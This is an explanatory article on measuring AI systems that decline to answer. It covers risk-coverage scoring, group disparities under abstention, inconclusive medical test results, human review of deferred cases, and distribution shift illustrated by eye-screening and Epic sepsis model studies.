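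Other researchers use "hallucination rate" to mean errors divided by all questions, which is 12% for Claude Fable 5.2, so any comparison of hallucination rates has to include the denominator.

Scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable either. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, so most models' net scores fell. Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 12 wrong out of 100, and the test then drops 20 of the questions it got right. Its net score falls from 68 to 60 (60 right minus 12 wrong, divided by 80 questions), while its hallucination rate stays at 60% because that rate excludes correct answers.

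### Comparing systems at equal coverage

Every score so far assigns a value to an abstention, intentionally or not. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all-item accuracy scores an abstention the same as an error, a hallucination rate over all questions scores it the same as a correct answer, and the net score places it halfway between the two. The paper compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors per question asked (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more correct answers (72% against about 5%). These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

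Evaluators can find out by varying how much a system answers. In 1970, Chow set out the basic theory of classifiers that may decline a case, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with assigning a penalty to each error and each rejection. The best rule is to answer when the probability of being right is high enough given those penalties, as with t above. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates are off. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave the choice between answering more and erring less its current name, the risk–coverage trade-off. Risk here is the share of answers that are wrong, or 1 minus accuracy when answering.

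To draw a risk–coverage curve, an evaluator has the system answer every case, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the risk for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The table shows this calculation for ten answers, eight right and two wrong, under two ways of estimating confidence. Method A ranks the two errors first and last, and method B ranks them fourth and fifth.

| Coverage | Risk, method A | Risk, method B |
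|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Method B is better for someone who needs answers to only three questions in ten, while method A is better for someone who needs answers to at least half. This kind of reversal is a good reason to compare systems at the coverage the product will have.

A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives only one point on this chart. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the competitor's threshold to match the model's coverage. They compared a model trained to abstain with its own starting version, to which they added an external filter that withheld low-confidence answers. The trained model made fewer errors at the same coverage, but when the filter used a strong confidence estimate, the two were equally good at choosing what to withhold. On average over nine combinations of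 model and question set, about 84% of the questions on which each abstained were ones the starting version would have got wrong. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers, which an ordinary abstention score would not have shown.

In OpenAI's SimpleQA table, GPT-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of the questions and gets 46% of those right. If someone used confidence estimates to filter o4-mini's answers down to the same coverage, its accuracy when answering would be 24% with a useless estimate and 50% with a perfect one. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 46% is near the top of that range, so it is probably more accurate at equal coverage, but the published percentages alone don't prove it.

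### The area under the curve

To summarize the whole curve in one number, researchers usually average the risk over all levels of coverage. This average is called the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better. For the ten answers above, it is 0.303 for method A and 0.194 for method B.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this number gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. The error that method A ranks first is part of every group of top answers, and it makes up a large share of the smallest groups. It contributes 0.293 of the 0.303, whereas the error in last place contributes 0.01. As a result, the area can get worse when the ordering gets better. If we judge the ordering by the number of pairs in which an error ranks above a correct answer, method A is better,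 with 8 such pairs to method B's 10, yet the area strongly favours method B.

Traub and colleagues instead divide the errors at each level of coverage by all cases, not only the answered ones, and then average the results across levels. An error's weight then grows in proportion to its rank. In the example, method A now scores 0.11 and method B 0.13, in line with the number of ordering mistakes. The score is the average chance that a case ends in an error that the system lets through. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of estimating confidence on six datasets, the new measure changed the ranking substantially on five.

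Whether the old weighting is a flaw depends on the use. A hospital that automates only the 10% of cases where its model is most confident is right to worry about errors among the highest-confidence predictions. But it should look at the risk at 10% coverage, since both areas also average over coverage levels it will never use. Traub and colleagues agree that ordinary risk is the right measure once a developer has fixed the threshold, and object only to averaging it over all thresholds.

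### Gaps between groups

When a model abstains more often, its remaining answers usually become more accurate on average, but some groups of people may not benefit. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested image and text classifiers on five datasets where the models were known to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients matter most because they may still be undiagnosed.

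Abstaining when confidence is low does not improve accuracy on such a group, because the model is confident in many of its errors. Suppose it is right about 40 of 100 patients who have fluid but no tube, and confident in 20 of those correct answers and in 40 of its 60 errors. If it abstains whenever it isn't confident, its accuracy on the patients in this group it does answer for falls from 40% to 33% (20 of 60).

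Jones and colleagues found this pattern in a dataset of celebrity photographs, where accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. As coverage dropped from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

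To test whether abstention was hurting the worst-performing groups, one study compared each model with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. The worst groups did better under the hypothetical model. Models trained to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention did not have this problem, and abstaining then helped every group. That training requires group labels, which a developer may not have. The classifiers were small by current standards, but any system that is confident for the wrong reasons could behave the same way. The average accuracy-coverage curve will not show the problem, so an evaluator needs each group's coverage and its accuracy on the cases the model answers.

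### Which measure for which use

If the costs are known, they determine the scoring rule. Suppose a correct automatic reply saves a company $4, a declined message saves nothing, and a wrong reply costs $12. A wrong reply costs three times what a correct one saves, so L is 3, t is 0.75, and the system is worth running only if more than 75% of its answers are right. This assumes that declining a message costs nothing, and whether that is true depends on what happens to the message next.

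| Use | Measure |
|---|---|
| Something else catches wrong answers cheaply, such as a proof checker | All-item accuracy, with an instruction never to abstain |
| A user wants to know how far to trust an answer they have received | Accuracy when answering, with coverage beside it |
| A company knows roughly what an error costs | Threshold score at the matching t, with the rule stated in the prompt |
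| The cost of an error is unknown or varies between users | Threshold scores at several values of t, such as 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Two systems abstain at different rates | Risk at equal coverage |
| A researcher compares confidence estimates without a particular product in mind | The whole risk–coverage curve, or Traub and colleagues' version of the area |
| An evaluator wants to know how often a model bluffs when it lacks the answer | Errors divided by all responses that are not correct, only between models of similar accuracy |
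| A system serves groups that differ in difficulty | Coverage and accuracy when answering, for each group |

If an evaluator publishes the numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions, readers can calculate most of these scores themselves, using whatever value of t they choose. Comparing systems at equal coverage also requires an answer and a confidence estimate for every case, including those a system would have declined.

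## Counting what happens to the cases a system declines

The last section's help-desk example assumed that declining a message costs the company nothing. In practice, an employee still has to answer the message while the customer waits. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know how well it and the employees do together, over all messages:

accuracy of the whole process = coverage × accuracy when answering + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of whoever handles the rest

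All-item accuracy sets the second term to zero, as if nobody dealt with the declined cases. Reporting the system's accuracy when answering as the accuracy of the whole process assumes that people do as well on the declined cases as the system does on the rest.

### Unclear scans for bladder cancer

The CT scan for bladder cancer shows how much depends on the next step. Shinkins and colleagues give the results for all 747 patients.

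| Scan result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Doctors describe a test with four measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. (In machine learning, sensitivity is called recall and the positive predictive value is called precision.)

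Shinkins and colleagues compare three ways of treating the 111 inconclusive results. Researchers can leave them out, which is common and seldom justified. They can also leave them out but report an additional figure, such as the share of scans with a clear result, though readers may overlook an unfamiliar number. Or they can count them as positive or negative, depending on what the clinic would do with these patients. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts above.

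| Treatment of the 111 inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% | 98% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Counted as wrong in every case | 88% | 83% | 56% | 97% |

The study considered the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder with a thin camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still have needed a rigid cystoscopy, as would those with a positive one, so the second row is the right one for this clinic. Sensitivity is almost the same in both rows, but a hospital that relied on the first row would expect 131 further examinations, one of them on a patient without cancer. It would actually have to do 242, including 102 on patients without cancer.

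If a clinic instead sent people with inconclusive scans home, the third row would apply, and the process would miss 18 of the 148 cancers rather than 8.

Cancer was present in 9% of patients with inconclusive scans, compared with 20% of all patients and 1.6% of those with a negative scan. The inconclusive scans were therefore not a random sample of all scans. Patients who had one were less likely to have cancer than patients overall, but their risk was still too high to send them home.

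### Failed tests and unclear results

Shinkins and colleagues separate invalid inconclusive results from valid ones. A result is invalid if it is missing or impossible to interpret, for example because bacteria contaminated a urine sample. It is valid if the test worked properly but the outcome is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, such as a growth on a cancer scan that may or may not be harmless. Repeating the test often resolves an invalid result, provided the failure had nothing to do with the disease, but it rarely resolves a valid inconclusive one, because the repeat should also be unclear.

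They recommend including valid inconclusive results in the main table, as above, and listing invalid ones separately with their causes. Under this distinction, a lost connection produces an invalid result and an abstention is a valid one, so abstentions will continue in production however reliable the servers are.

Medical researchers often don't report either kind. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well studies followed a reporting guideline and found that 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) reported such results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently.

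*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews 110 articles on statistical methods for handling such results. The simplest methods count every missing result as positive, as negative or as wrong, and often give biased estimates. More advanced methods predict each missing result from what is known about the patient. Stahlmann and colleagues found that researchers hardly ever use the advanced methods for the test under study, partly because they are hard to find and few come with working software. They advise researchers to anticipate why results might be missing and to specify in the study protocol how they will handle them.

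A follow-up, *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* (Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf, 2026), compared seven methods on simulated data. Its 729 scenarios varied the test's accuracy, the number of patients, how common the disease was, and how many results were missing and why. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the resulting estimates, was nearly unbiased when recorded patient characteristics explained the gaps. All seven methods were substantially biased when the chance of a result going missing depended on the result itself.

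Even a perfect imputation would only show how the test would have performed if it had given every patient a result. That is useful when better equipment could prevent the invalid results, but it does not help a clinic that sends every patient without a result to a specialist, because the clinic needs to know what the specialist will find.

### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking it. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), funded by the system's maker, tested it at ten primary care practices. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs. Professional photographers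 then took better ones of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre graded these to provide the correct answers.

IDx-DR gave no verdict for 33 of the 852 patients graded by the reading centre because it classified their photographs as too poor. Abràmoff and colleagues excluded these 33, ten of whom had the disease, from sensitivity and specificity, and reported the share of patients with a verdict (96.1%) separately. The table shows the effect of including all 33.

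| Treatment of the 33 patients without a verdict | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as "no disease" | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| Counted as referred to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. The target for sensitivity was 85%, and whether the plain count meets it depends on how these 33 patients are counted.

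The third row matches the official instructions. The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, requires clinics to retest or refer every patient who gets no result, because they may have sight-threatening disease or a cataract. But a referral only helps if the patient goes and the specialist finds the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease. If half of the ten patients went and the specialist found 73% of the disease, three or four of them would get a diagnosis. Sensitivity would then be about 85% rather than 88%, even if every patient the system flagged was correctly diagnosed.

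The trial also includes a worst-case calculation for a different group, the forty patients whose correct answer was unknown because they had no grade from the reading centre. Assuming the system was wrong about all of them lowered sensitivity from 87.2% to 80.7% and specificity from 90.7% to 89.8%. This calculation still leaves out the ten patients with disease whose photographs the system rejected. Counting them as missed too would lower sensitivity to about 77%.

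Although 96.1% of patients eventually received a verdict, only 64.7% had usable photographs on the first attempt. Some needed up to five more attempts, and 23.6% needed drops to widen their pupils.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Beede, Baylor et al. (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a Google system for the same disease by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. MIT Technology Review covered the study in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The system was over 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. To protect that accuracy, its developers had set it to reject images below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

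Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Slow internet caused further delay. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

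Whether these patients were worse off than before depends on how the old process worked. Beede and colleagues describe nurses emailing normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back within one or two weeks. For abnormal-looking photographs, some nurses used instant messaging and usually had a recommendation within days. The magazine reported waits of up to ten weeks. The AI system gave most patients a much faster answer, but patients whose images it rejected now had to travel to another clinic. The average wait could therefore fall while these patients' experience got worse.

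Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If a fifth of those screened had needed a specialist because of a bad photograph, specialists would have had 540,000 extra appointments a year, or 2,700 each. The reported rejection rate is for images, so the share of patients could have been different. After the study, Google's team considered training nurses to judge borderline cases themselves and adapting the model to handle imperfect images.

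Both eye-screening studies are now several years old, and neither shows how often current systems reject a photograph. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger Thai study with data from 2018 to 2020, reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. Of its 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how much work the rejections caused. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated a newer system, AEYE-DS, in three studies with over 1,200 patients in total.

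### How accurate people are on the cases they receive

Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 (95%) of those right. It passes the other 200 to reviewers who are right 90% of the time on average. A planner who applies that average expects another 180 correct answers, for an overall accuracy of 94%. But if the reviewers get only 70% of these harder cases right, they add 140 correct answers, and overall accuracy is 90%.

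The same reviewers would also have got 900 right if they had handled all 1,000 cases. They get 140 of the 200 hard cases right, so they must get 760 of the other 800, the same number as the system. The system therefore saves 800 reviews without improving accuracy. That may well be worth paying for, but the planner expected a different benefit.

Cases that are hard for a system are often hard for people too, because the photograph is blurred or the message is ambiguous. A study of remote eye screening in a US city, *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, found that different kinds of eye specialist varied little on high-quality images, but varied more on whether an image was good enough to grade and on what referral to recommend. These findings concern agreement rather than accuracy, but when two specialists disagree about the same patient, at least one is wrong.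 Reviewers can do better than their average if they have information the system lacks. For example, an employee can phone the customer, and an eye doctor can examine the patient in person.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Separate rules defer a note to a clinician if the model's confidence is low, the text does not support the predicted category, or the language looks risky. In a test on 5,000 notes, the rules let the model answer 72.3%, and it was right on 84.4% of those. With no deferrals, it was right on 71.5% of all notes, so it would have been right on only about 38% of the deferred ones. The rules were therefore good at finding the model's weak cases, and much can depend on how well the clinicians handle them.

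Ali and colleagues did not test clinicians on the deferred notes. If clinicians got 70% of those notes right, the whole process would be about 80% accurate, and if they got 90% right, it would be 86% accurate. Even if they got every deferred note right, accuracy would reach only 89%, because the remaining errors are in notes that no clinician would see. Some deferred notes may also contain too little information for anyone to classify, so a clinician would have to go back to the patient.

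An evaluator can measure reviewers' accuracy by giving them a random sample of declined cases whose correct answers are known from another source. The reviewers should have the same information and time as in real use, including the system's tentative answer if the product displays it. The sample need not be large. If reviewers get 70 of 100 declined cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Declined cases make up only a fifth of the total in the example above, so a 9-point error there would shift overall accuracy by only 1.8 points. Including some cases that the system answered would also show whether reviewers do better than the system on those.

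### When declining is the better outcome

Declining a case is worthwhile if the reviewers prevent enough errors to pay for the review and the delay. Let p be the system's chance of being right on a case and q the reviewers' chance. If the system answers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it declines, the expected cost is (1 − q) × the cost of an error, plus the costs of review and delay. Declining is therefore cheaper when

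p < q − (cost of review + cost of delay) / cost of an error

The right-hand side is the threshold t from the scoring rules, derived from what happens to a declined case. Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $8 and the delay costs $4. If the reviewers are right on 70% of the declined cases, the system should decline when its chance of being right is below 58%. A company that used the reviewers' average accuracy of 90% instead would set the threshold at 78%. The system would then decline a case it has a 75% chance of getting right, even though answering costs $25 on average and declining costs $42 ($30 for errors and $12 for review and delay).

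The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors in medicine are rarely equally harmful. Clearing all 33 patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejected would have missed ten people with the disease, while referring them all would have sent 23 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Referral is the better choice if missing one patient is worse than 2.3 unnecessary appointments, which most doctors would probably accept for a disease that can cause blindness. The system also wrongly cleared 25 other patients with the disease, who would have been better off if it had rejected their photographs and they had been referred. Examining everyone with an inconclusive bladder scan would mean about ten unnecessary examinations for each cancer found.

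The harm from delay also depends on the task. The FDA notes that diabetic retinopathy progresses slowly, so a wait of some weeks may do little harm as long as the patient turns up. If a bank's fraud system holds a payment for review, an hour's delay can lose a sale.

Delay can also grow if there are too few reviewers. If a system hands over 200 cases a day and the reviewers can handle 180, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 working days it reaches 600 cases, and a new case waits more than three days. A stricter confidence threshold would make the system's answers more accurate but lengthen this queue, so whoever sets the threshold has to know how many cases the reviewers can handle.

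## Comparing the test set with production traffic

A help desk can use last year's messages to measure its system's coverage and accuracy and its reviewers' accuracy. Those figures apply next year only if the new messages and the conditions in which the system answers them resemble last year's.

### Four ways production can differ

The mix of inputs can differ between the test set and production. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis warning model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over 198,494 hospital visits, the model's ROC AUC (here, roughly the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without) was 0.89. But two thirds of those visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission,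 and sepsis was rare among them. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the ROC AUC was 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the model only on admitted patients should rely on the lower figure.

The frequency of outcomes can also change, even if the system recognizes each outcome as well as before. Suppose a screening test flags 80% of people who have a disease and clears 80% of those who don't. If a share f of the people screened have the disease, then

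share of positive results that are right = 0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f))

This is 63% when f is 30% and 41% when f is 15%. An evaluator who knows f in production can recalculate the figure if the two rates of 80% still hold there.

The correct answer for the same input can differ between the test set and production. Hospitals use several definitions of sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues graded the same scores for the same visits against three of them. The ROC AUC was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

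Finally, the context around an input can differ. A language model's reply depends on the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), the documents and tools it can use, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any stored information about the user. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B passed 26 of 30 tests on answering from supplied documents, but only 9 when generic rules were added to the user's prompt. Stricter instructions about output format helped the same model extract data, so an evaluator can't assume a prompt change that helps with one task won't hurt another.

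### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong's team at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found a ROC AUC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83.

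Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis. It also caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

Differences in both the definition of sepsis and the patients contributed to the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis,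 cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The first model's performance also depended on what data was available when it was used. It took antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by starting treatment. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model was no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any tests or treatment. A test that includes later data counts the doctor's suspicion as part of the model's performance.

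The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, removes some of these weaknesses and lets each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found ROC AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. All four systems had tuned the new model, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from tuning.

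Although the overall figures were good, health systems needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also found that the new model's ROC AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no similar drop.

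### Seven eye-screening systems on veterans' photographs

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven automated systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere. The photographs came from routine screening in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and the researchers kept the poor-quality ones. Measured against the clinics' original grades, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

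The clinics' graders made some of those errors. Measured against specialists' regrading of 735 of the screening visits, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. One system roughly matched them on both, and two others caught more cases (93%) but raised more false alarms. The worst system missed 26% of the most advanced cases, while the graders missed none when the photographs were good enough to grade.

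Of the systems' positive results, 42% to 63% were right in Seattle but only 25% to 39% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap partly to how common the disease was, which they put at 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta. But those shares include photographs too poor to grade, which the study counted as cases to refer. Without them, 13.7% of Seattle's screening visits and 12.3% of Atlanta's showed retinopathy. Nearly all of the difference came from visits with ungradable photographs, which made up 16.2% of the total in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta. Atlanta's staff routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils and retook bad pictures. The way a clinic takes photographs can therefore affect how common the disease appears to be.

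The veterans' clinics also refer patients with any retinopathy, whereas many health systems refer only those with moderate or worse disease. Of the visits with retinopathy, 72% had only the mild form. A system built for the higher threshold would be marked wrong on most of these visits for giving the answer its designers intended.

Readers can't compare these results with each product's earlier test scores, because Lee and colleagues agreed not to reveal which company made which system. Only five of the 23 companies they invited completed the study, and the other 18 companies' systems might have done better or worse. *From validation to public health impact* cites more recent and more favourable evidence, a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%. Those figures cover only gradable images, so a clinic like Seattle's would need to account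 for its ungradable images before using them.

### Changes in what people ask language models

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, present LENS, a framework that uses WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on requests from one period, user group or place, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's reply was better than that of the same base model fine-tuned on requests that matched the test.

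The table shows the average results. MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, and similar collections score near 1. Random samples of the English requests scored 0.96 against each other. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

| What differed between training and test | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
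| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Across all 192 settings, the mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons. A reply can lose a comparison and still be good enough, so this does not mean accuracy fell by 73%. The study did not measure how many replies were wrong.

The results over time are much milder, partly because the matched model trained on every month up to and including the test month, so its training data overlapped with the older model's. The results for user groups and locations are surprisingly lopsided, and the prompts may not explain all of it. The small models learned from the replies of various OpenAI models, so if the style of those replies varied between groups, the matched model could have won partly by imitating the right style. The study is a good warning for a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first few customers, but it is less relevant to one that uses a large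 general model without fine-tuning.

### One question in 800 accounts

Most benchmarks send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) examined what users get instead by having 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the same prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any account.

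Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films or restaurants. When asked about companies, the models recommended Tesla in 93% of replies generated without an account and 35% of replies to real users. People have different tastes, so this variety isn't an error, but a company that checks its product's recommendations offline would miss most of what its users see.

Only four prompts were benchmark questions with a right answer, and Wang and colleagues chose questions on which the models' answers already varied. On one medical question, each of the four possible answers went to at least one user. This shows that the account can change an answer, but we can't estimate how often from four hand-picked questions.

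For a broader estimate, Wang and colleagues ran 514 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU for ten simulated users, giving the model either an invented profile or someone's past conversations. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without one. The scores varied by about as much as the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. The researchers conclude that personalization could completely reorder such a ranking. That would require it to affect the leading models differently, since an equal drop for every model would leave the order unchanged, and they tested only two models.

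Users also word the same question in different ways. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rephrased benchmark problems and tested eight models on three benchmarks. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one phrasing was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every phrasing. This gap can be much larger than any drop in scores that users see. If a model has an independent 90% chance of solving a problem under each of 20 phrasings, it will solve only 12% of problems under all of them and nearly 100% under at least one, but a user who asks once will still get a right answer 90% of the time. The gap matters more to someone who needs the same answer every time.

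### When the ranking survives

A shift in the data may lower every system's score without changing which system is best. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data, which included new versions of standard test sets, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data also tended to do better on the shifted data, whatever their design or amount of training. The link was weaker for some artificially altered images and for a set of tissue slides.

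Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a correlation of 0.81 between models' accuracy on data like their training data and their accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy dropped more where the frequency of outcomes had changed more. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most language models scored lower on paraphrased questions, but their ranking stayed largely the same. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that sort texts by subject and got a similar order on artificial library records and on two real collections.

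These correlations depend partly on comparing very different models. If a study includes both weak and strong models, the overall order can hold even if the leaders change places. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with more and less specific prompts. Some models moved up to ten places on one measure because many mid-ranked models scored within a point or two of one another, but the strong models stayed well apart from the weak ones.

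Some exceptions are larger. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models moved six or seven places in rank on average between common-sense tests and practical tasks, and the top three had little overlap. The task changed as well as the inputs, but people who choose a model by its benchmark rank often use it for a different task too.

A stable ranking is enough to drop clearly weak candidates before an expensive trial, or to choose between two systems whose performance is far apart. But evaluators need more than a ranking to decide whether the winner is good enough to release, where to set a confidence threshold, or how many reviewers to hire. Epic's second model performed better than its first at all four health systems, so a hospital could have chosen between them using another hospital's data, but it could not have copied that hospital's alarm setting.

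### Checking how similar the two sets are

The checks below need a random sample of production requests, each stored with everything the model received: the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the earlier turns and the user's message. Before release, messages that customers send to human staff can substitute for production requests, although people may write differently to a machine.

The simplest check is to group the test set and production traffic by a feature such as topic, language, length or number of turns, and compare each group's share of the two. Here is an invented example for a help desk.

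| Type of message | Share of test set | Share of production | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 30% | 95% |
| Refunds | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Photo of a damaged item | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| None of these | 0% | 15% | unknown |

The test score is 87.5%. Weighted by their shares of production traffic, the three known types contribute 69 percentage points and the unknown type adds between 0 and 15, so production accuracy would be at most 84%. Reweighting doesn't account for differences within a type, such as customers' photographs being darker than those in the test, or for differences that nobody thought to categorize.

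An evaluator can use a classifier to look for differences without a list of categories. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of test items and production inputs, trains the classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. If its accuracy is about 50%, it has found no difference. If its accuracy is 65%, at least 30% of the test items (twice the accuracy, minus one) would have to be replaced to match production, give or take sampling error. In the example, a classifier given only the type of each message could reach 65%.

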